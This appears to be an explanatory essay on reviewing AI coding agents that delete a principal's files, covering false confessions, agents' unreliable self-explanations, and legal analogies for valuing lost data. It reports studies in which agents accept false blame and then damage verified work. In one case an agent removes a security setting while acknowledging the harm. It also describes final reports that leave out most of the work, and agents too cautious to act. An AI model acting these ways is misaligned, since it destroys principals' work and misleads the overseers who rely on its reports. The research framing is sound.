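They ran 14 recent models in Claude Code, and the table shows seven of them. In a false confession, the agent accepted at least some of the blame. The last column is calculated from the first. Suppose a reviewer starts at even odds that an agent was at fault. If the agent falsely confesses at rate f, the reviewer should put the probability that it was at fault at no more than 1/(1 + f) after a confession. That maximum assumes that agents at fault always confess.

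| Model | False confessions | Runs that damaged correct work | Probability of fault after a confession, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.5% | 12.5% | 97% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 8.7% | 19.7% | 92% |
| Kimi K3 | 17.0% | 23.4% | 85% |
| Grok 4.5 | 29.0% | 27.3% | 78% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.0% | 48.2% | 71% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 51.8% | 60.1% | 66% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 68.7% | 60.0% | 59% |

A confession from the first model would therefore be fairly strong evidence, while one from the last would be almost no evidence. But the exact percentages may not apply to a real review. The agents could not check the accusations, and an agent with a full log might reject the blame more often. Another language model judged whether each agent had accepted the blame, and its judgements matched experts' labels in 85 per cent of the runs the experts audited. The study included no true accusations, so it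 did not measure how often agents deny faults they did cause.

Some agents did damage without being misled. In one task, a manager blamed a website's security certificate setting for a fault. GPT-5.6 Sol acknowledged that removing the setting would disable secure connections and that there was no replacement, but removed it anyway. On average, agents were less likely to defend work they had just finished and checked than work that came with saved evidence.

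Questioning an agent that can still change the translator's disk could therefore cause a second loss, so a reviewer should remove that access first. Mao and colleagues also tested precautions with GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax M3. Telling the agents to demand new, checkable evidence before reversing verified work cut false confessions from 39 to 17 per cent of runs, and damage from 42 to 13 per cent. Blocking the next irreversible action whenever the transcript looked like a false confession, or showed the agent overlooking the evidence, cut damage to 11 per cent.

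### Whether the stated reason is the real one

An agent that correctly says it caused a loss may still be wrong about why it did so. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) describes experiments from 1977 in which people made the same kind of mistake, giving plausible but incorrect reasons for preferring one item to another. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that a language model writes an explanation of its answer by the same process as any other answer, without access to information about how it reached the original.

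In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) asked models the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint favouring one answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had evidently changed its choice, but the model often defended the new answer in its written reasoning without mentioning the hint.

The most effective hint was a fabricated earlier reply in which the model seemed to have already chosen that answer. Like the people in the choice blindness experiments, an agent might therefore defend a deletion it never made if a faulty log records the deletion as the agent's.

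Mirtaheri and Belkin could predict these switches from a model's internal activity before it had written any reasoning, about as well as another model could after reading all the reasoning. But they tested only three small models, and a reviewer without access to an agent's internals couldn't use the method.

Training can also encourage rationalization. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025), models trained towards goals that conflicted with rules they were given later produced plausible justifications for breaking those rules and played down the possible harm.

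An explanation can be false even when its details are accurate. *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026) tested how three older models explained wrong actions by another automated system. Two of them each confidently justified 16 of 20 wrong actions, and the third justified 19. The models cited correct figures but presented the errors as sensible caution about costs or as following a forecast.

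Self-criticism can be just as misleading. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), researchers asked six models to match answers to authors by age, then told them the correct matches and asked them to explain their reasoning. One model mentioned stereotyping in 68 of its 114 explanations, far more often than the others, and it was also the most biased.

The summaries agents write when nobody has accused them of anything leave out most of their work. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared agents' final messages with logs of real coding sessions. On average, a message referred to about one action in eleven, and messages from sessions that later needed human correction were no more complete. The further an agent had departed from its plan, the more its message tended to resemble the plan rather than what it had done.

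An agent can leave out routine steps without deceiving anyone, since few people want a list of every file it opened. But a translator who reads "cleared the cache and freed 40 GB" would not learn that the recordings were gone. Asking another model to check the message may not help much. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked a sample of 99 claims by hand and found 63 that the log didn't support. Their model had accepted 37 of those 63.

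An agent's confession is most useful as a list of things to look up, because it may mention a command or a file that the reviewer can then find in the log. It can't establish why the agent acted, whether the data is beyond recovery, or how much the translator valued the recordings. The agent may have read emails about the recordings, but the reviewer can read those too.

### Judging a decision by how it turned out

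Reviewers can also misjudge a decision once they know its outcome. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), the psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey asked people to judge other people's decisions, such as a doctor's decision to operate. Participants read what the doctor had known beforehand, including the risk, and how the operation had turned out. They rated the doctor's thinking as better if the operation had succeeded, even when everything else was the same. The participants who were asked said outcomes shouldn't affect such ratings, even though outcomes affected their own.

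Unlike hindsight bias, this outcome bias can mislead even a reviewer who knows exactly how likely each result was.

Suppose one agent checks that a backup opens, deletes the translator's archive, and the backup drive fails the next day. Another agent deletes an archive without checking, and the owner turns out to have a spare copy. A reviewer who looks only at the results would criticise the first agent and excuse the second. If there is no record of what an agent checked, the result is some evidence of how careful it was, because careless agents probably cause more losses. With a full log, the reviewer can judge the checks directly.

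The opposite error is to invent a grave loss because the agent behaved badly. If an agent ignored an instruction, deleted 40 GB in seconds and then wrote an abject apology, a reviewer may feel that something important must have been lost. A reviewer who keeps thinking of uses for old recordings will eventually find an impressive one. Early reports can also overstate a loss. Jacobs, in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, described the loss of several months of PocketOS's records as permanent, but Railway recovered them within days.

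The reviewer can avoid both errors by judging the agent's conduct separately from the size of the loss. An agent that deletes files without permission has behaved badly even if nobody will ever want the files.

### Safeguards for the review

The following safeguards draw on research into other kinds of decision, and it is not known how well they would work in reviews of agents.

Before anything goes wrong, a company can decide what will count as evidence that an unlisted option mattered, such as a use the principal mentioned before seeing any list. It can also decide how likely or important a lost use must have been for the loss to count as serious. Setting these criteria early would make it harder for the company to tighten them when its own product is at fault, or to loosen them because a story is in the news. As with sampled goals, customers as well as the developer should help choose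 the criteria.

Telling reviewers to ignore the outcome probably isn't enough, because Baron and Hershey's participants already thought they should. It would be better not to tell them. A reviewer could read the log up to just before the deletion and judge whether going ahead was reasonable, without learning whether the backup worked. Since being asked to review a deletion suggests that something went wrong, the company could mix in deletions that nobody complained about. Hiding the outcome won't work for famous cases like PocketOS, because a reviewer who follows the news already knows what happened.

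Logs are the best check on convenient explanations, as long as someone other than the developer or operator holds a copy. The company should save them before anyone questions the agent, because the questions become part of the session and may prompt new actions.

A second reviewer should value the loss without knowing who caused it. The company could tell this reviewer only that the archive is gone, so that annoyance with the developer or sympathy for an embarrassed employee doesn't affect the estimate. Amazon's reply to a report about its agent shows how easily people mix the question of fault with the question of how much was lost. Amazon said both that a user was at fault and that the event was extremely limited.

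The reviewers can't work entirely separately, because whether the agent should have asked first depends on how valuable the files looked at the time. The person judging the agent needs to know which filenames and messages it had seen, but doesn't need to know that a publisher queried a quotation six months later.

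## Reaching a finding when the evidence is thin or conflicting

The reviewer estimating the value of the loss may now have an interview, some records of what the translator did, a score on sampled tasks and the answers of similar translators. These will seldom give the same figure. Even if they do, the same mistake may have affected several of them, so the reviewer should work out which kinds of evidence can share a mistake before counting how many agree.

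### When agreement counts

Epidemiologists, who study the causes of disease in populations, use a method called triangulation. Lawlor, Tilling and Davey Smith (2017), in *Triangulation in aetiological epidemiology*, describe it as combining several approaches whose main biases are unrelated. If the approaches agree, their answer is more credible, especially if their biases would have pushed the results in opposite directions. Pooling similar studies, by contrast, mainly makes an estimate more precise, as *Occupational differences in COVID-19 incidence, severity, and mortality in the United Kingdom* explains.

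Suppose the translator calls the recordings important and also pays a recovery firm. Each is three times as likely if the recordings mattered as if they didn't. A reviewer who starts at even odds and treats the two as independent gets odds of 9 to 1, a probability of 90 per cent. But if the shock of the loss caused both, the payment adds almost no evidence, and the probability stays near the 75 per cent supported by the translator's statement alone.

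Several kinds of evidence can share an error in this way:

- The interview and recovery spending both depend on the translator's shock, their hopes of a rescue and what they believe is missing.
- The interview and the sampled tasks share an error if the translator helped to write the tasks or estimate the scores.
- The sampled tasks and the evidence from similar translators share an error if both rest on the same picture of the profession, for example because one language model wrote the tasks and simulated the translators.
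- A partially pooled estimate already includes the translator's own answer, so comparing it with the interview counts that answer twice.

The best checks on an interview are therefore records from before the deletion and the answers of other translators who still have their files. But all four methods depend on the same inventory, so if the reviewer wrongly believes every interview has a transcript, all of them may lead the reviewer to underestimate the loss.

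Sources with opposite biases are also useful. An access log tends to understate the value of something kept as a precaution, while an interview soon after the loss tends to overstate it. If both suggest that the recordings mattered, neither bias can explain the agreement. But if the log is empty and the translator calls the recordings priceless, the reviewer has learned little, because the two biases could have produced that result.

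*A guide for planning triangulation studies to investigate complex causal questions* recommends choosing approaches that complement one another. A reviewer with time for only two methods should therefore pair the interview with old records rather than recovery receipts.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion about algorithms that learn what people want. It proves that combining two sources narrows the possibilities if each rules out something the other leaves open. Most sources from the same environment seem to leave similar things open, so the paper suggests gathering data from several environments. For the translator, one month's records from a cloud folder that charges for storage might add more than another year's records from a disk where storage is free.

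### What each method needs and finds

The costs in this table are rough judgements, since nobody has measured them for reviews of agents.

| Method | What it needs | What it can detect | Typical error | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interview | A principal who remembers the material and is willing to talk | Plans, private reasons and passive-use value | Too high while a rescue or compensation is possible, and sometimes too low later | A few hours, with a second session after a week or more |
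| Past and later behaviour | Logs, backups or receipts, and knowledge of what else the person could have done | Actual use, and deliberate choices to keep or rescue something | Misses things kept as a precaution, and can mistake panic for value | Low if the records are in order, higher if someone has to search for them |
| Sampled goals | Both states rebuilt, and a list of tasks fixed in advance | Uses that nobody had thought of | Depends on the list, and easily misses rare tasks | Highest, because it may take well over 100 tasks |
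| Similar principals | Enough comparable people, and a reason for choosing that group | Answers that are implausibly high or low | Too low for people with unusual attachments | High for the first case, low for later ones that can reuse the survey |

### When two sources disagree

The usual way to combine two pieces of evidence is to multiply their likelihoods, which are the probabilities of seeing each piece if a given answer were true. Suppose the translator says the recordings were worth $1,000, the translator's past behaviour suggests $100, and the reviewer assumes a typical error of $100 in each figure. If the errors follow bell curves, the calculation gives $550 with a typical error of only $71, so the reviewer would be confident of a value that neither source supports. The typical error would be the same if both figures had been $550.

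In *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021) studied how algorithms that infer preferences should handle conflicting evidence. In their example, Alice says that she wants avocado toast but almost always eats cake. She may have said toast to impress her friends, or she may want to eat healthily and choose cake in moments of weakness. Either way, her words or her choices are an unreliable guide to what she wants. The researchers recommend falling back on a wider range of possible preferences that takes both sources seriously.

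The right width for the range depends on what can go wrong. Each source might be right about some features and wrong about others, or the truth might be a compromise between them. In another example, an assistant has to book Alice a flight, and the choices run from $1 for nine hours to $9 for one hour. She has asked for the shortest flight but has usually bought cheaper ones. The assistant should allow that she might want any of the flights, and ask her. Where the two sources agree, the range should stay narrow, because a wide one would make the evidence useless for deciding anything.

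A reviewer can do the same with $1,000 and $100 by reporting the whole range and looking for a fact that would explain the gap.

### The archive, part by part

Every input in this table is invented. Some of them have appeared in earlier examples.

| Evidence | Cache (12 GB) | Recordings (25 GB) | Drafts (3 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview | The translator doesn't know what it was for | Mentions checking quotations without a prompt, with a 30% chance of needing a $400 trip instead, so $120 | Mentions no use without a prompt, then picks 3 of 10 drafts and 2 of 8 decoys |
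| Behaviour | Emptied it twice last year | Played four in the month before the deletion, and later paid $600 for an even chance of rescue, so at least $1,200 | Looked through the drafts of an older book last year and deleted them |
| Sampled tasks | No score changes | One task in 50 needs them, and the chance of completing it falls by 0.6 | The chance of showing how a passage changed falls from 0.7 to 0.5 |
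| Similar translators | All 20 clear theirs | Would spend 40 hours restoring theirs, so $1,200 at $30 an hour | Two of 20 keep old drafts |

The cache is an easy case because software can rebuild it in an hour, and nothing suggests that the translator needed it during that hour. After establishing this, the reviewer could have skipped the other methods.

The evidence about the drafts is thin. Once corrected for the decoys, the translator's choices from the list suggest that fewer than one draft in ten mattered. The translator also chose to delete similar drafts last year. The sampled tasks show that the translator lost some ability to explain old changes, but not that they would ever have wanted to. The reviewer should report a small loss of ability and no good evidence that it mattered. This finding is weaker than "the drafts were worthless", and a letter from the editor asking for the missing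 versions could overturn it.

The evidence about the recordings conflicts. To convert the sampled tasks to dollars, suppose the translator faces 40 tasks in two years and each failure requires a $400 trip. The expected loss is then 40 × 0.02 × 0.6 × $400, or about $190. The four figures are therefore $120, $190, $1,200 and $1,200. Their average is about $680, which none of the evidence supports.

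The two low figures are less independent than they look, because both are based on a trip cost of $400. If a trip costs $800, both figures double. Both also include only tasks that need a recording's contents, which leaves out any value in simply having the recording. The two high figures come from different people, but either might cover more than the recordings or overstate what people would actually give up.

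The reviewer therefore checks when the translator paid the $600. The invoice shows that the translator approved the charge within an hour of discovering the loss, before seeing a list of missing files. In an email from the same hour, the translator told a friend that a finished manuscript was gone too, though it turned up on a laptop the next day. So the translator was paying to recover both the manuscript and the recordings, and the reviewer can't tell how much of the $1,200 belongs to the recordings. The reviewer sets the payment aside, which settles part of the conflict.

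The other translators' figure of 40 hours is harder to dismiss. They were answering a hypothetical question, and people often promise more than they would give. But they may also have been thinking of something the low figures omit, such as the voice of a speaker who has died. When the reviewer asks, the translator says that one of the eight speakers has died and her interview meant a lot, but can't put a figure on it.

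No other evidence is available, so the reviewer leaves the rest of the conflict unsettled. The reviewer can report that the recordings were worth about $120 to $190 for checking quotations and possibly as much as $1,200 in all, with the difference depending mainly on how much the voices meant to the translator.

Whether this uncertainty is a problem depends on the decision. If the question is whether the recordings were worth a moment of the translator's time to protect, the answer is the same at $120 and $1,200. But the right amount of compensation depends on which figure is correct, so somebody has to bear the risk that the chosen figure is wrong.

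### The jewel that nobody could examine

Nobody can now play the recordings to check whether they were clear or whether they supported the published quotations. English and American courts have faced similar problems with lost evidence, though their rules apply to agents' mistakes only by analogy.

In *Armory v Delamirie* (1722), a chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith's shop. An apprentice pretended to weigh it and removed the stones. When the boy refused the goldsmith's offer of three halfpence and asked for the jewel back, the apprentice returned only the empty socket. The boy sued. According to the case report reprinted in Persey's *Desert island judgments*, the Chief Justice told the jury to presume that the jewel was "of the finest water", meaning the best quality, unless the goldsmith produced it and showed otherwise.

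The surviving evidence still limited what the jury could presume. Witnesses from the trade priced the best jewel that would fit the socket. In *Gray v Haig and Son* (1855), the court applied the same limit to a whisky agent who had destroyed his account books. It presumed whatever was most unfavourable to him and consistent with the facts admitted or proved. In *Malhotra v Dhawan* (1997), the Court of Appeal added that the presumption can settle a real doubt but doesn't require a judge to accept evidence that the judge disbelieves.

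In the translator's case, the list of deleted files is like the socket. If it shows 25 GB of audio in files of plausible lengths, a reviewer applying this rule would presume that the recordings played properly and were easy to hear, but not that they included a famous speaker who appears nowhere in the translator's notes.

The rule makes most sense when the person who took the thing can still produce it. The goldsmith could avoid the highest valuation by handing over the jewel, and the presumption kept him from gaining by hiding it. Neither reason applies to an agent that deleted the only copy by mistake, because its developer can't produce the recordings, however strongly the reviewer presumes against it. But both apply to a host or developer that still has a snapshot or log and refuses to share it.

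A further reason, which can apply even when a party acted by mistake, is that whoever made the facts impossible to establish should not benefit from the doubt. In *Indian Oil Corporation v Greenstone Shipping SA* (1988), a ship's owners had mixed their own oil with a customer's, and nobody could separate the two. The court said that a wrongdoer who prevents proof of how much he took is liable "to the greatest extent possible in the circumstances".

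Porat and Stein (1997), in *Liability for Uncertainty*, develop this idea under the name "evidential damage". They would place the burden of persuading the court on the party whose fault damaged the evidence. Porat, in *Liability Under Uncertainty*, argues for holding people liable when they negligently make the facts of a case more uncertain. This proposal fits a careless agent well, but it would not cover an agent that first checked that a backup opened, if the backup drive then failed the next day.

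Courts have not fully adopted the proposal. Stein wrote in the Petrie-Flom Center's *Judicial Opinions* (2014) that one American medical ruling came "very close" to expressly recognising it. In 2010, England's Court of Appeal overturned a decision in favour of an employer because the employer had breached its duty over noise measurements, according to the headline of Post's *Law report*.

### Data lost before a trial

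Rule 37(e) of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure covers electronic information that a party should have kept for a lawsuit. EDRM's *Rule 37* reproduces the rule and the drafting committee's 2015 note on it. The rule applies only if the party failed to take reasonable steps to preserve the information and nobody can restore or replace it from elsewhere. The court then has two sets of powers.

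If the loss has caused prejudice, meaning harm to another party's position in the case, the court may order measures "no greater than necessary to cure the prejudice", such as letting both sides present evidence about the loss to the jury. If the party that lost the information meant to keep it from its opponent, the court may go further and presume that the information was unfavourable to that party, or even decide the whole case against it.

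The committee did not say who has to prove prejudice, leaving judges to decide which approach suits each case. Its note says that when the contents of the lost information are hard to establish, it may be unfair to put the burden on the party that didn't lose it. But it may be reasonable to ask that party for proof if the contents are fairly evident, the information seems unimportant, or enough other information survives.

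A reviewer could divide the archive in the same way. Everybody knows what a cache contains, so a translator who claims that losing it was serious should have to show why. But if only the names and lengths of the recordings survive, asking the translator to prove what was on them would let the party that deleted them use the deletion as a defence. The reviewer could instead accept a credible account from the translator unless the developer has evidence against it.

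The note also explains why the strongest measures require intent. Someone who destroys a document to keep it out of court probably thought it would hurt them, but a document lost through carelessness might have helped either side. Before 2015, several federal appeals courts allowed the unfavourable presumption for negligence, according to *Rule 37(e)* (2015). The 2015 change did not affect physical evidence. Allman (2024) describes the intent now required as "specific intent" to deprive another party of the information.

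When an agent mistakenly deletes a folder without looking inside, the deletion is no evidence of how valuable the contents were. If the log shows that an agent deleted files to conceal an earlier error, a reviewer has better grounds for presuming that the files would have revealed that error. Even then, the presumption would be about the agent's conduct, not about how much the principal valued the files.

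The committee put recovery first, so a court should take no further measures if somebody restores or replaces the information. That suits a lawsuit, where the information only has to be available in time for the trial. The same rule would be too lenient on an agent whose principal needed the files while they were missing, as PocketOS's customers did.

### A one-in-four chance

In November 1908 the actor and theatre manager Seymour Hicks offered to employ twelve women chosen through a newspaper competition. About 6,000 sent in photographs. Miss Chaplin came first in her district and so became one of 50 finalists, from whom Hicks would choose the twelve himself. The judgment in *Chaplin v. Hicks* (1911), available on Trans-Lex, records that his letter inviting her to an appointment went to her London address while she was working in Dundee. It reached her too late, and Hicks chose the twelve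 after seeing the other 49 finalists.

A jury awarded her £100, and Hicks appealed, arguing that nobody could put a value on a chance that depended on his own choice. The Court of Appeal disagreed. Lord Justice Vaughan Williams accepted that the jury's figure might be guesswork, but said the uncertainty did not free the wrongdoer from paying damages.

The value of a lost chance is the probability of the benefit multiplied by its worth. Four of the winners were to earn £5 a week for three years, four £4 and four £3, which averages £4 a week, or £624 over the three years. With twelve places for 50 finalists, the calculation is

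12/50 × £624 ≈ £150.

*Chaplin v Hicks* (2021) points out that the jury's award of £100 is not a quarter of £624, and that nobody explained how the jury had reached it. The jury may have allowed for what the plaintiff could earn elsewhere.

When Miss Chaplin first sent in her photograph, her chance was only 12 in about 6,000, so it was worth about £1.25. Lord Justice Farwell said her case would have been very different if she had never reached the final, and that a jury might properly award only a shilling for a very slender chance. A reviewer should therefore value an option by the chance that existed when the agent closed it.

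The court's reason doesn't depend on dishonesty. Hicks had promised Miss Chaplin a chance, and she lost it because he didn't take reasonable steps to let her attend. The translator had a chance to use the recordings, and an agent can destroy that chance as completely by mistake as on purpose. This rule is the easiest of the three to apply to agents, at least for measuring the loss. Whether anyone owes compensation is a separate question, because a developer may not have made a promise like Hicks's.

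The calculation also needs figures. Miss Chaplin's lawyers could count the finalists and the prizes, but Lord Justice Vaughan Williams accepted that some losses might be impossible to assess because the necessary figures didn't exist. For an option nobody had listed, the reviewer has to get the figures from old correspondence, sampled tasks or similar people.

Suppose 100 translators each lose recordings that have a 30 per cent chance of being needed, and doing without them costs $400 if they are. Thirty translators will then lose $400 each, or $12,000 in total. Pelled's *All-or-Nothing, or Something* explains that civil courts usually ask only whether a claim is more likely than not to be true, and award either full damages or nothing. If a reviewer decided each case that way before any queries arrived, nobody would get anything, because 30 per cent is less than half. If the reviewer presumed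 that every recording would have been needed, the developer would pay $40,000. Paying each translator $120, which is 30 per cent of $400, would bring the total to $12,000, but 70 of them would get money for a loss that never happened and the other 30 would get much less than they lost.

### The price of presuming value everywhere

If a reviewer who feels sorry for the translator presumes that everything an agent deletes was valuable, developers could stop agents from making even worthwhile deletions. Suppose an agent is clearing 1,000 old folders. Deleting each one saves $20 in storage, and one in a hundred holds something worth $500. Deleting them all would save $20,000 and destroy about $5,000 worth of material. But if a reviewer would value every folder at $500, the developer faces $500,000 in claims and will make sure the agent deletes nothing. The agent could do better than deleting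 all or none by asking about folders that look unusual and deleting the rest, but the developer will not allow this if the reviewer would presume that the rest were valuable too.

Before 2015, litigants behaved much like that developer. According to the committee note, they spent too much effort and money keeping data because they feared severe penalties if a court later decided they had kept too little. The committee asked only for reasonable steps and warned judges about hindsight, because a party may know a lawsuit is coming without knowing what it will be about.

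Agents were also too cautious in experiments by Krasheninnikov and colleagues. In a small simulated kitchen, an agent could turn flour into pasta or dough, and dough into cake or avocado toast. None of these steps was reversible. When one source favoured cake and the other toast, the sensible action was to make dough and stop. With the two methods that gave the most balanced weight to the sources, the agent sometimes did nothing. In another test, both sources also gave pasta a little weight. With the methods that allowed for errors in each source, the agent then left the flour unused, which kept every dish possible but made no progress towards any of them.

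A presumption of value also makes findings less informative. If every deletion counts as a serious loss, an agent that looked for transcripts before deleting the recordings gets the same finding as one that didn't look. Stein argues in *Of Two Wrongs That Make a Right* that if the aim is to deter harmful acts, only information available before the act should count. A use for the recordings invented a year later could not have made the agent more careful. Principals might also become less careful, since someone who expects full payment for any lost file has less reason to back it up or to mention that it matters.

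These drawbacks are smaller if the translator has to offer some sign of value before a presumption applies, such as a record from before the deletion or a use they mentioned without being asked. The recordings would qualify because the translator had played four of them the month before. The reviewer could then presume that the files were playable, but would still have to judge from the evidence how likely the translator was to need them. The drafts would not qualify unless some new sign of their value turned up.
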